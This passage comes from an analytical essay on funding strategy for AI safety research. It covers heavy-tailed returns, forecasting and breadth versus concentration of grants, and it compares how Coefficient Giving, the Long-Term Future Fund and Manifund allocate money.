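The UK's AI Security Institute has also built a free tool similar to Docent. If developers can switch to it easily, Docent's counterfactual impact is smaller than the number of its users suggests. (Its impact could also include inspiring the alternative.)

Companies adopt research that helps them, as they did with RLHF, and that research may have little to do with catastrophic risk. Research that persuades a company not to release a dangerous system produces no tool to adopt and perhaps no public record. Adoption is most informative for tools with no obvious commercial use, because a company that adopts one probably thinks it improves safety.

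### Asking experts

Experts can consider effects that adoption and funding don't measure, including harm. Richardson worried that a $200,000 grant to the research group Epoch AI for a new benchmark might speed up AI development, because developers can train models on the kind of problems that benchmarks contain. The benchmark would have counted as a success if judged only by follow-on funding or number of users.

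Experts disagree even about small, finished projects. Richardson counted a survey of AI safety research among Manifund's favourite grants, but Neel Nanda, one of its funders, was less enthusiastic. Richardson also listed Dan Hendrycks's grant to a new publication among those that suited the programme less well, and Hendrycks objected that the publication was only a couple of weeks old. Manifund has also used an AI model to rank its past grants, and chose the model's top five and its number eight for a list of its greatest successes. However, a model working from public information will probably rank projects that are already famous higher.

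Like Sempere's grades, a ranking shows which grants were better but not by how much. A funder could instead ask experts how many times as valuable one project was as another, but errors in their estimates would make the tail look heavier than it is. Suppose true values are lognormal and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, so the top 1% of projects hold about 9% of the value. If an expert makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 on the same log scale, the standard deviation of the estimates will be about 1.8, and the top 1% will seem to hold about 30%.

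Averaging the logarithms of ten independent experts' estimates would bring that figure down to about 11%, close to the truth. But experts who read the same forums and talk to the same people would share many errors, which averaging does not remove. A funder who finds a very heavy tail in one person's estimates should therefore suspect that some of it is noise.

### Forecasting what a grant will do

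Forecasts let a funder compare its expectations with results. By 2022 Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions about grants, and 743 had come due. Coefficient Giving reports that events happened about as often as staff had predicted, except that staff were overconfident at probabilities of 90% or more. Their Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better.

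Staff were better at calibrating their predictions than at telling which events would happen. They would have had to improve at the latter to do much better, and Coefficient Giving wasn't sure this was worth the effort. GiveWell found that it had been slightly too optimistic about its grants, and that it had sometimes made predictions about future analyses that it then didn't finish in time.

We can learn little about hits from these results. Only 13% of Open Philanthropy's predictions covered four years or more, and its hits were supposed to take at least five. The Brier score also barely penalizes the mistakes that would hurt a hits-based funder most. If a grant has a 0.1% chance of an enormous success and the funder estimates it at 1%, the funder overvalues the grant tenfold, but its expected score gets worse by less than 0.0001.

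FutureSearch, which sells an AI forecasting tool, has tried to forecast the effect of the money itself. For each of 18 open AI safety proposals, it estimated the chance that outsiders would make serious, documented use of the project's new work by the end of 2028 if a donor gave nothing, part of the requested amount or all of it. FutureSearch's *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* explains that a donor should ignore what a donation signals about a project's quality and ask only what the money changes. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

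| Proposal | Request | Chance with no donation | Chance with full donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | $1 million | 39% | 70% |
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% |
| Transluce | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% |
| Forethought | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |

Timaeus's past success, including its 53x, is a poor reason to give it more money. In the forecast, it had one of the best chances of success without a donation, but because it is now part of a richly funded organisation, a donor could raise that chance by only three percentage points.

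The forecasts are cheap enough to use as a starting point, but nobody will know how accurate they were until the end of 2028. FutureSearch also ran an ordinary AI agent on three of the proposals. For one on verifying how developers train their models, the agent gave a 28% chance of success without a donation, while FutureSearch's tool gave 11%. The agent found favourable evidence that the tool missed, including that the project's leader sits on an EU expert panel.

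Comparing projects is harder still, because each has its own target. The target for ControlAI, a campaign group, is the signatures of 250 parliamentarians, and the target for Transluce is documented use by two AI developers or government safety institutes. According to FutureSearch's forecasts, a dollar donated to AI Safety Camp raises the chance of success about 64 times as much as a dollar donated to Forethought, but that is no reason to think it does 64 times as much good. FutureSearch warns against reading the forecasts as a ranking.

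A forecast with a single target also can't show how large a success might be. Asking about two targets of different sizes would help. Suppose forecasters give a research tool a 20% chance of reaching at least 10 organisations and a 1% chance of reaching at least 100. If the numbers follow a power law over that range, the chance falls by a factor of 20 when the target rises tenfold, so α is 2.3. If the second forecast were 2%, α would be 2 and the average would be infinite. Few people can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance, and a funder would need hundreds of similar forecasts to check whether its forecasters can.

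### How many hits it takes to see a tail

Suppose that someone solved all these problems and could measure the impact of each grant exactly. Estimating the tail would still take a lot of grants. If impact x follows a power law above x_min, then ln(x/x_min) follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/(α−1). An average of n such values typically misses by a fraction 1/√n of its size, so the standard error of α is roughly

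(α−1)/√n

With 23 grants in the tail and an estimated α of 2.3, the standard error is 1.3/√23, or 0.27, so the 95% range runs from about 1.8 to 2.8. At 2.8, the top 1% of grants in the tail hold about 13% of its value, and the average grant is worth only slightly more than twice the minimum. At 1.8, the average is infinite. These two values of α lead to very different funding strategies, and 23 grants are too few to tell which is closer to the truth, even if the value of each grant were measured perfectly.

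We would learn even less from Sempere's 23 grants, because n counts only grants in the tail. In Prencipe's data on European venture capital, 244 of 2,065 finished investments, about 12%, were large enough to be in the tail. In the last column below, we assume the same proportion for grants.

| Grants in the tail | 95% range for α | Share of the tail's value held by its top 1% | All grants needed |
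|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 1.8 to 2.8 | 12% to nearly everything | 200 |
| 100 | 2.05 to 2.55 | 19% to 82% | 850 |
| 300 | 2.15 to 2.45 | 24% to 54% | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 2.22 to 2.38 | 28% to 44% | 8,500 |

A funder would need about 73 grants in the tail, or roughly 600 altogether, to rule out an infinite average when the estimated power-law exponent is 2.3. Telling a power law from a lognormal would take more than 300 in the tail, or about 2,500 altogether, by the rule of thumb that Prencipe cites. The two rounds that Sempere reviewed had 28 grants between them, including five that Sempere left out. At that pace, the Long-Term Future Fund would need more than 40 rounds to reach 600 grants and about 180 to reach 2,500. Funders could get there sooner by pooling their records, but they would first have to agree on how to compare different kinds of results, such as parliamentarians' signatures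 and interpretability tools.

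## How many bets a heavy tail implies

If every project has the same expected value per dollar, and payoffs rise in proportion to the money spent, dividing a budget among more projects doesn't change the expected total, even in a heavy-tailed field. A $10 million budget that returns $2 per dollar on average has an expected return of $20 million whether it goes to one project or a thousand. Breadth, the number of separate and reasonably independent bets in a portfolio, changes only how far the result is likely to stray from that average. People who think a field is heavy-tailed often advise funders to back many projects, since nobody knows which one will be the hit. That advice may be right, but it doesn't follow from the heavy tail.

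Karnofsky assumes a risk-neutral funder, one that cares only about expected value, since he treats a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as equal to preventing 500 for certain. Anyone who accepts his argument still needs a separate reason to make a hundred grants instead of one.

The number of projects matters to a funder that wants to be fairly sure of at least one success. Suppose each project has a 1% chance of returning 200 times its cost and otherwise returns nothing. The expected return is 2x however many projects it funds, but the likely results depend heavily on that number.

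| Projects | Chance of at least one hit | Chance of losing money overall | Chance of 4x or more overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% | 26% |
| 300 | 95% | 20% | 8% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3% | 0.3% |

With ten projects, the funder will probably lose everything, but a single hit would return twenty times the budget. With a thousand, it will almost certainly make a profit, though not a spectacular one. A funder may have good practical reasons to prefer the larger portfolio. For example, after ten years without a hit, donors might lose patience, and staff would have no successes to learn from.

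Funding more projects also raises the best payoff in the portfolio. Under a power law, the typical largest of n payoffs grows like n^(1/(α−1)), so at α = 2.3, ten times as many projects make the largest payoff about six times as large. But if the budget is fixed, each project gets only a tenth as much money. In the next table, the power law starts at 1x, so the expected return is 4.3x.

| Equal-sized projects | Typical best payoff per dollar | What it adds to the return on the whole budget |
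|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8x | 0.80x |
| 100 | 46x | 0.46x |
| 1,000 | 269x | 0.27x |

The best project improves, but the funder's stake in it shrinks faster.

### The exception below α = 2

Dividing a budget among more projects shrinks the stake in each one, but if α is below 2, the best payoff grows faster than the stake shrinks. At α = 1.8, funding ten times as many projects with the same budget makes the best one add about 1.8 times as much to the overall return.

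Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, proved a stronger result. If independent projects all follow the same power law and its average is infinite, spreading money more evenly raises the chance of exceeding any given total, so even a funder that loves risk should divide its money equally among all the projects. At α = 2, a single project has a 50% chance of returning more than twice the minimum, and splitting the same money between two projects raises the chance to 64%. For ten times the minimum, the chances are 10% and 11.5%.

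Chen and colleagues also proved that this cannot happen when two portfolios have the same finite average, because the one with the better chance of passing each mark would have a higher average.

The result reverses for losses. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review of this research, explains that diversification makes the total loss larger. If the harms from AI grants had such an extreme tail, spreading the same exposure over more projects would raise the chance that total harm exceeds any given level.

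The exception doesn't strictly apply to research funding, even though several of the exponents for venture returns and patents are below 2, because real payoffs have ceilings, which make their averages finite. Two half-sized projects still have a better chance than one full-sized project of passing any total up to half the ceiling, and their chance becomes lower only somewhere above that. If the ceiling is high, an extreme tail is a fairly good reason to diversify for a funder that cares about ordinary successes, but not for one that cares only about the average.

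### Seven companies or the whole market

Peter Thiel thinks power-law returns call for very few investments. He advises venture investors to choose seven or eight promising companies that could each return ten times the money. He thinks few businesses deserve strong conviction, and that an investor who backs a hundred is probably thinking sloppily. He has granted that backing a hundred companies that each had a chance of returning 100x would work just as well in theory, but thinks that in practice this becomes more like buying lottery tickets. His firm, Founders Fund, aimed for seven to ten companies per fund. He said the best investment in its 2005 fund was worth about as much as all the others together.

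Othman used the AngelList data to argue the opposite. He simulated fund managers who each picked ten of the 1,808 investments at random, and compared them with an investor who put equal amounts into all of them. Before fees, this market portfolio beat 66% of the managers. The most common result was a small profit, well below the market's return, because most managers missed all of the biggest winners.

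Before fees, a random ten-company portfolio has the same expected return as the whole market. If 66% of managers trail the market, the other 34% must beat it by about twice as much, on average, as the 66% trail it. Othman found that the best of 50,000 random portfolios typically returned about 19x.

After fees, the market beat 74% of managers, eight percentage points more than before fees. Othman assumed that managers take 10% of the capital over the life of the fund and a fifth of its overall profit, while AngelList takes a fifth of the profit on each winner. He repeated the exercise with five artificial sets of returns, in which the winners followed a power law with an α of 2.3. The market typically beat 73% of managers before fees and 78% after, so the result probably comes from the shape of the returns and not from anything peculiar to AngelList's companies.

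Thiel's advice assumes that he can pick good companies, while Othman's simulation assumes that nobody can. An investor whose picks are 20% better than average has a higher expected return than the market even when holding only ten companies, but may still underperform the market more often than not. Othman's percentages show how often concentrated portfolios underperform when investors have no skill, so they don't show whether concentration is a mistake for a skilled investor. The evidence on investors' skill only modestly supports Thiel's advice.

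A better argument for making few bets is that investors have limited attention. Paul Graham told Thiel's students that people can stand to sit on only about a dozen company boards. Grantmakers who advise grantees and help them hire face a similar limit, though those who only send money don't.

Even a funder with hundreds of projects cannot count on a predictable total payoff. If payoffs are lognormal and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 2, the standard deviation of a single payoff is 7.3 times its average. For 100 equal projects, the standard deviation of the total is still 73% of its average, and for 1,000 it is 23%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 5,400 projects. Scherer and Harhoff gave the same warning based on their data on inventions, but they also concluded that those running a programme often need a sizeable number of projects to be reasonably confident of a notable success.

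### Ten large grants or a hundred small ones

A funder with $10 million might make ten grants of $1 million, each with a 3% chance of a hit, or a hundred grants of $100,000, each with a 1% chance. The better choice depends on what a hit is worth.

| | Ten large grants | A hundred small grants |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of hits | 0.3 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one hit | 26% | 63% |
| Expected payoff if a hit's value is proportional to the grant | 3 | 1 |
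| Expected payoff if every hit is worth the same | 0.3 | 1 |

(The payoffs are in units of one hit from a small grant.)

The large grants are three times as good if ten times the money makes a hit ten times as valuable. The small grants are more than three times as good if $100,000 is enough to get the full benefit. The two plans are equally good if the larger grant makes a hit 3.3 times as valuable. A theorist who needs little besides a salary is probably closer to the second case, and a team that trains large models is probably closer to the first.

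It also matters whether the 3% comes from the extra money or from the funder picking the ten best proposals. If the funder picked the best, those ten would have had a 3% chance with small grants too, and they may well be among the hundred. If they are, the other ninety have a chance of about 0.8% each. By funding only the ten, the funder then gives up 0.7 expected hits in return for putting ten times as much money into each of them.

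That exchange is worth more to a funder with good judgement. Suppose a funder scores 1,000 proposals whose values are lognormal, again with a standard deviation of 2 for the logarithms, and funds either the top 10 or the top 100. The table shows how valuable the funder's choices are compared with the average proposal. It also shows how much more valuable a project must become with ten times the money for ten large grants to beat 100 small ones.

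| Correlation between score and log value | Top 10 | Top 100 | Increase in value needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10x |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 8.3x |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 5.9x |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 4.2x |

At the venture firm discussed earlier, the partners' scores had a correlation of 0.1 with returns (though not with the logarithms of returns). A funder that predicts no better than those partners gains little by concentrating on its favourites. If the correlation were 0.5, the funder's top ten choices would be more than twice as good, on average, as its top hundred.

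A heavy tail therefore strengthens the case for concentrating funding when a funder can pick well. If the standard deviation of the logarithms were only 0.5, the same correlation of 0.5 would make the top ten a quarter better than the top hundred, because there would be no exceptional projects to find.

### Why the favourites disappoint

Even if a funder's estimates are right on average, it will usually overrate the proposals it ranks highest. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats an example from James Smith and Robert Winkler, the decision analysts who introduced the term. Someone estimates the value of three options that are all worth zero, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so whoever chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by that much. With 100 worthless options, the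 highest estimate averages 2.5.

The bias shrinks as the candidates' true values move further apart, which Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected an error in their original simulation. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) likewise describes the bias as most serious when many candidates are close to the top. A heavy tail can protect a funder by making the best project stand out, but not if the funder's errors are as large as the differences between projects, which is quite possible for alignment research.

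The standard remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for similar projects. If σ_t is the standard deviation of the true values and σ_e that of the errors, and both follow bell curves, you keep only this fraction of the gap between an estimate and the average:

1 / (1 + (σ_e/σ_t)²)

For payoffs that vary by large factors, the calculation uses logarithms. If the true logarithms have a standard deviation of 1 and the estimation errors have one of 1.5, the fraction of a proposal's apparent advantage to keep is 0.31. A proposal that looks 100 times as good as a typical one should count as 100^0.31, or about four times as good. GiveWell made a related adjustment for deworming, multiplying its estimate by 0.13 because of doubts about whether the main result would replicate.

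The right fraction is hard to know because a funder rarely learns how large its errors were. It also depends on the funder's goal. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that correcting the estimate for the chosen option and minimising regret about the choice can require different methods.

If all the estimates are equally reliable, this correction leaves the ranking unchanged but shrinks the top project's lead, so a funder facing diminishing returns should give that project less and spread the rest more widely. If some estimates are much less reliable than others, the correction can change which project comes first. Suppose 100 proposals are each worth 5 and estimated with an error of 1, and another 100 are each worth 4 and estimated with an error of 2. The highest estimate averages 7.5 in the better group and 9 in the worse one.

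A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried that the curse may distort comparisons between causes, because the value of AI safety research is much more uncertain than the short-term benefits of giving poor people cash. *The best cause will disappoint you*, by titotal, also treats the curse as a problem for charity rankings. The same thing could happen among AI safety grants. A strange theoretical proposal is harder to assess than a software tool, so a funder that looks for very large upside will tend to find the proposals it understands least.

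### What ten times the money buys

The best evidence on grant size comes from universities. In *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016), Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues compared the grants that each of 12,720 Québec researchers received between 1998 and 2012 with the papers they published between 2000 and 2013. They assumed that output is proportional to funding to the power β, so a β below 1 means that papers increase by a smaller percentage than funding.

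For health, natural science and engineering, and social science, they measured the number of papers, the average citations, and the number of papers among the most-cited 10% in their speciality. All nine values of β were between 0.08 and 0.32. At the highest value, ten times the funding was associated with 2.1 times as many papers. In the central example, a large grant has to be worth at least ten small ones, so these figures strongly favour small grants.

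The result is sensitive to a few dozen outlying researchers. When Mongeon and colleagues removed statistical outliers, β rose to between 0.27 and 1.22. For highly cited papers in natural science and engineering, which is the measure closest to a hit in the field closest to AI, it rose from 0.24 to 1.22. At 1.22, ten times the money would go with about 17 times as many highly cited papers.

The 20 best-funded researchers in each field received between 27 and 40 times as much as their colleagues and published between 5 and 19 times as many papers. But many were deans or department heads, who may have lent their names to grants that other people used, and older researchers may have attracted money for past work. So although large grants went with fewer papers per dollar, the data don't show that the same researcher would waste a larger grant.

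Mongeon and colleagues cite a study of 720 American bioscientists in which a 10% larger laboratory budget went with 7.5% more articles. Returns diminished in that study too, but much more gradually than in the full Québec data.

A well-known simulation gives more dramatic support to small grants, but it deserves less weight. *Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018) simulated 1,000 people over 40-year careers. Unlucky events halve a person's capital, and lucky events double it if the person is talented enough to take advantage. Without funding, 32% of the most talented people finished with more capital than they started with. That share rose to 69% when everyone received one unit of funding every five years, but only to 34% when the same total went to the most successful tenth.

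The measure almost guarantees this result. Someone who starts with 10 units and ends with 11 counts as much as someone who ends with 40,000, and the most successful tenth have usually passed 10 already. A hits-based funder cares about the total, which depends mostly on the few people who end with the most. The model is a reasonable warning against treating past success as proof of talent, but it can't show how large grants should be.

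Grants can also be too small. The Québec curves generally rose fastest up to about C$50,000 a year. In natural science and engineering, they kept rising more slowly until about C$300,000 and then fell. Mongeon and colleagues weren't trying to find the best grant size, and a salary in AI research costs far more than C$50,000. But most projects need some minimum amount of funding to achieve much.

A funder should choose the grant size that gives the most expected value per dollar. Suppose a $10,000 grant has a 0.02% chance of a hit, a $50,000 grant 0.6%, a $100,000 grant 1% and a $1 million grant 3%. Spending $1 million on grants of a single size would then produce 0.02, 0.12, 0.10 or 0.03 expected hits, respectively. If all hits are worth the same, $50,000 is the best of these sizes.

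Assessing applications also costs money. If each grant takes $10,000 of staff time, assessing ten grants uses 1% of a $10 million budget and assessing a hundred uses 10%. In the example, counting this cost for both grant sizes cuts the lead of the $50,000 grants over the $100,000 grants from a fifth to a tenth. Careful assessment therefore makes it expensive to fund many small grants. A grantmaker could assess applications for small grants less thoroughly, but it would then lose some of whatever skill it has.

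### When one good answer is enough

So far, every hit has added its full value to the total, but the second solution to a problem is often worth much less than the first. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, compared research with throwing darts at a board of 100 cells. Each cell has a payoff drawn from a very skewed lognormal distribution, and a second dart in the same cell earns nothing. Scherer generated 40 boards with the same formula, and their largest payoffs ranged from $58,010 to $1,065,124.

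If each throw cost $6,000, someone with perfect aim would make 22 throws on an average board. With random aim, 50 throws was the best of the numbers Scherer tried. When throws cost $4,000 or less, it paid to make at least 100.

A low cost relative to the average payoff favours many throws at the dartboard, however skewed the payoffs are. The dartboard therefore doesn't quite support Scherer's conclusion that a more skewed distribution calls for more parallel projects. If the average payoff is m, the next throw after n earlier ones is worth m × 0.99^n on average, since 0.99^n is the chance that it hits a new cell. Throwing remains worthwhile until that value falls below the cost. If the average payoff is twice the cost of a throw, the right number of throws is 69, whether the payoffs are all alike or one cell holds nearly everything.

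Skew does matter when people will use only the best result. An AI company, for example, may adopt the best available training method and ignore the rest. If payoffs follow a power law with an α of 2.3, the best of ten projects is worth on average about 23 times the smallest possible payoff, and the best of a hundred about 136 times. For a thin-tailed exponential distribution with the same average payoff, the figures are 13 and 22. The ninety extra projects therefore add more than eleven times as much value under the power law as under the exponential. This is probably the strongest argument that a heavy tail calls for many bets, though it needs the extra assumption that one winner replaces all the others.

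### Research directions that fail together

A hundred grants can amount to far fewer than a hundred independent bets. Suppose they all support one research direction that has a 10% chance of working on future AI systems. If it works, each grant has a 10% chance of a hit, and if it doesn't, they all fail. Each grant still has a 1% chance overall, and the expected number of hits is still one. But the chance of at least one hit is only about 10%, roughly the same as for ten independent grants. Spreading the grants evenly across ten such directions, each independent of the others, would raise that chance to 49%, compared with 63% for a hundred independent grants.

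A rough general rule uses the average correlation ρ between the results of any two grants:

effective number of bets = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the example with one direction, ρ is only about 0.09, but this reduces 100 bets to the equivalent of 10 independent ones. Making more grants can never raise that number above 11.

If every hit adds its full value, a risk-neutral funder can ignore this, because the average hasn't changed. But if one hit would solve the problem, a portfolio with a 49% chance of a hit is much better than one with a 10% chance. Scherer similarly argues that an organisation that favours certain technical approaches will hit the same cells of the dartboard more often, which lowers its average payoff.

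Alignment projects often share assumptions. Most work on interpretability depends on researchers being able to understand the computations inside future models. Behavioural tests depend on models acting roughly the same when they aren't being tested. Making fifty grants of one kind may protect a funder well against weak researchers but hardly at all against a wrong assumption. A funder's mistaken belief about how AI will develop can also affect every grant it chooses.

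In 1942 the American atomic bomb programme was supporting five very different ways of producing material for a bomb, each expected to cost around $100 million, and it continued four of them into production. The experts' ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 they rated centrifuges among the most promising, but the programme cancelled the centrifuge plant less than a year later. Two of the other methods together produced the material for the Hiroshima bomb. If the programme had backed only its favourite in 1941, it might have chosen the wrong method, though few funders have a large enough budget to back so many.

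The breadth that matters here is the breadth of the whole field. A donor who provides 1% of the money for alignment research can make the field more diverse by putting it all into one neglected direction, but a donor who provides half of the money would make the field less diverse by doing the same.

### Starting small

A funder can decide in stages how many projects to back. Scherer calculated how many to fund when each has a 1% chance of solving a problem, costs $1,000 and takes a year. Only one solution is needed, and it brings benefits of $25,000 a year until year 25. The funder can run all the projects at once, or run them in yearly rounds and stop as soon as one succeeds.

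| Rounds | Most projects it would fund | Average number it funds | Chance of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 108 | 66% | 1.0 years |
| 2 | 174 | 123 | 83% | 1.4 years |
| 3 | 222 | 126 | 89% | 1.7 years |
| 4 | 264 | 127 | 93% | 1.9 years |

With four rounds, the funder can plan for more than twice as many projects as with one, because it will probably not have to pay for them all. On average it funds only 19 more projects, and its chance of success rises from 66% to 93%. No one in this model learns from the failures, so the whole gain comes from being able to stop early. Most of the financial gain comes from going from one round to two.

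Waiting has a downside, which could be serious if AI develops quickly. If a solution is useless after the first year, the four-round plan has funded only 66 projects in time and has a 48% chance of success, compared with 66% for funding everything at once. Scherer found the same trade-off in an older example about fighter aircraft. Building two prototypes at once had an expected total cost of $88 million and took 51 months. Building up to three, one at a time, and stopping at the first good one cut the expected cost to $80 million but took 66 months.

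Staged funding can do more if early results show which projects deserve more money. For example, the funder with the $10 million budget could spend half of it on fifty grants of $100,000, each with a 1% chance of being a potential hit. After a year, it would divide the other $5 million among the projects that look promising. If its review picks out 80% of the potential hits and only 5% of the rest, about three projects will pass, and each will have a 14% chance of being a potential hit, up from 1%.

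| Plan | Expected number of hits | Expected money in hits |
|---|---|---|
| Ten grants of $1 million | 0.3 | $300,000 |
| A hundred grants of $100,000 | 1 | $100,000 |
| Fifty small grants, then an informative review | 0.5 | about $700,000 |
| Fifty small grants, then an uninformative review | 0.5 | $100,000 |

If payoffs are proportional to money, the third column applies, and staging with an informative review does more than twice as well as the ten large grants. If a small grant is enough, the second column applies, and staging does worse than the hundred small grants but better than the ten large ones. A funder that doesn't know which case it is in might sensibly choose the staged plan, provided its review is informative.

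Development Innovation Ventures worked this way. The Center for Global Development describes its three tiers: small awards for pilots, larger ones for rigorous tests, typically randomised trials, and the largest for expanding what had worked. Over 14 years, the programme made 327 investments and funded more than 150 randomised trials. Innovations that already had evidence behind them were more likely to reach over a million people, which suggests that early results carried real information. (The programme's own money may also have helped the better-tested ones to spread.)

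Even Thiel, who wants a short list at the start, concentrates further as results come in. When he looked back over Founders Fund's portfolios, he found that the fund should always have used its right to invest more when a smart investor led a new round at a higher price, and should never have invested more when the price was flat or falling.

A venture investor who waits for good news pays more for the shares. A second year of research costs a grantmaker about the same whether or not the first went well, so funding in stages is cheaper for philanthropists than for investors. But good news also attracts other funders, so a project that has done well may no longer need the grantmaker's money. A second grant does the most good when the grantmaker has learned something that others haven't noticed or don't believe.

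Alignment projects vary widely in how soon a funder can tell whether they are working. A team that builds a testing tool can show within a year whether it finds faults that other tools miss. But after a year, a theoretical programme that will lead to a breakthrough may look much like one that will lead to nothing. A funder that insists on early results would therefore drop good theory along with bad, so it has to either commit several years of money at the start or leave theory to a funder that will.

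## How safety funders divide their money

The main funders of AI safety differ widely in how many projects they back. Coefficient Giving employs specialists who look for projects and make mostly large grants. The Long-Term Future Fund took applications from anyone and made hundreds of small grants, until its managers closed it in August 2026. Manifund gives individuals their own budgets to grant as they choose, which is known as regranting, and their grants are smaller still.

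### Coefficient Giving's large grants

In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (9 September 2026), Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, reported that the organization had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

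Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution. That is around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it started as a nonprofit, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026). Geoffrey Irving leads the new organisation, and its founding team came from the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving was chief scientist, and from Timaeus. Resolution plans to spend the money on researchers and on computing power, much of it for AI systems that help with alignment theory.

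Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160 million, of which $108 million is unconditional, according to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Those conditions protect Coefficient Giving from paying for researchers Resolution never hires, but not from backing a research direction that fails. The process took six weeks from the first conversation, and Resolution has no other funder yet.

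Oehlsen names three more large grants. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted, is due to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI is due to get $68 million over three years, more than double what it received in the previous four. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, got an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved that grant 12 days after first talking to him. These three grants and Resolution's total about $308 million, nearly a third of the $1 billion.

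Decisions are faster partly because fewer people have to agree. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In 2018, each specialist had to convince Karnofsky and Tuna of the case for half of their grants by value. The change fits Karnofsky's preference for few vetoes, but it removes chances to catch a harmful project.

Oehlsen wants to hurry mainly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Coefficient Giving also expects much more philanthropic money to enter the field, and organisations need time to grow before they can use it well. Coefficient Giving wants its strongest grantees to attempt more, with bigger budgets for computing and salaries. It still expects to turn down many good proposals, and Oehlsen says it is limited mainly by staff time.

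Few of Coefficient Giving's projects come from unsolicited applications. In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of its AI teams, described three sources: proposals, renewals of earlier grants, and new organisations that staff design before recruiting a founder. His team had shifted towards the third source because many important gaps had attracted no good applications, and it closed a call for proposals to make time for this work.

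### A fund open to anyone

The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017, when few others made grants for AI safety. Its payout report *April 2023*, by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), lists 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000. The fund accepted 37% of applications. Over the next 11 months, according to *May 2023 to March 2024*, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), it made 141 grants worth $5.36 million and accepted 19% of applications. With less to spend, the fund made fewer grants but kept their average size about the same.

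By 2025 it was down to 20 grants worth $1.2 million. In total, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. The Resolution grant is more than four times that total.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed mainly for reasons other than money. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's departing head wrote that other funders now made many small grants too, that the managers had other valuable work to do, and that some of the most exciting grants created legal or reputational risks for the fund's parent charity. Most of the managers had worked part-time and spent the rest of their week on research or running organisations. The departing head thought this was an advantage, because full-time grantmakers rarely know any one area deeply enough to back an idea that others overlook.

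EA Funds, which ran the fund, has chosen a full-time head for its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, partly so that applicants get quick and reliable answers. The new fund accepts applications from anyone, which EA Funds argues will bring in projects that a foundation designing its own would miss. It expects most grants to be under $150,000, and it explicitly expects power-law payoffs, with an occasional "home run" making up for the rest. But it started with only about $1 million, enough for 27 grants of the old fund's average size.

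### Budgets for individuals

Manifund gives each of its regrantors a budget, typically $50,000 to $200,000 under its plans for 2026. A regrantor can support a public proposal on Manifund's website or ask someone to submit one, and doesn't need a committee's approval. Manifund handles the payment and publishes the grant. Good regrantors can get more money. Many of the best have been employees of AI companies.

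According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects by mid-2026. In the latest cycle, from April 2025 to June 2026, they made 146 grants worth $2.0 million. About half of these were for $5,000 or less, and the ten largest accounted for 42% of the money.

There were fewer separate bets than grants, because some projects received grants from more than one regrantor. Five regrantors gave a combined $365,000 to Forethought, which studies how to prepare for superintelligent AI, and seven of the eight best-funded projects in the cycle received money from at least two regrantors.

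| | Coefficient Giving | Long-Term Future Fund | Manifund's regrantors |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they find projects | Own research, renewals, some applications | Open applications | Personal contacts and public proposals |
| Who decides | A specialist and one approver | Mostly part-time managers | One person |
| Number of grants | 232 in 2025 | 327 in 16 months | 146 in 15 months |
| Average grant | $1.8 million | $37,000 | $14,000 |

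Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000. A part-time grantmaker may know of two or three excellent projects through work or friends, while a professional with millions to spend has already funded the obvious ones. This can be true even if the professional is the better judge, provided that returns diminish fast enough.

Suppose the value of a professional's next dollar falls by 20% each time total spending doubles. Once spending has grown from $100,000 to $30 million, the next dollar is worth only 16% as much as at the start. A newcomer would then do better even if their first grants were only a fifth as good as the professional's were. If the value falls by only 5% with each doubling, the newcomer's first grants have to be about two-thirds as good to match the professional's next dollar. Manifund hasn't measured this decline, so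 its claim is plausible but unproven. Its best evidence is a handful of early successes, including Timaeus with its supposed 53x return.

The claim is most convincing when the professional would otherwise have added the last $100,000 to a $70 million grant. But regranting can't easily replace a large foundation. Giving away $1 billion a year in budgets of $200,000 would take 5,000 regrantors, and someone would have to choose them.

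### How much comes from one organisation

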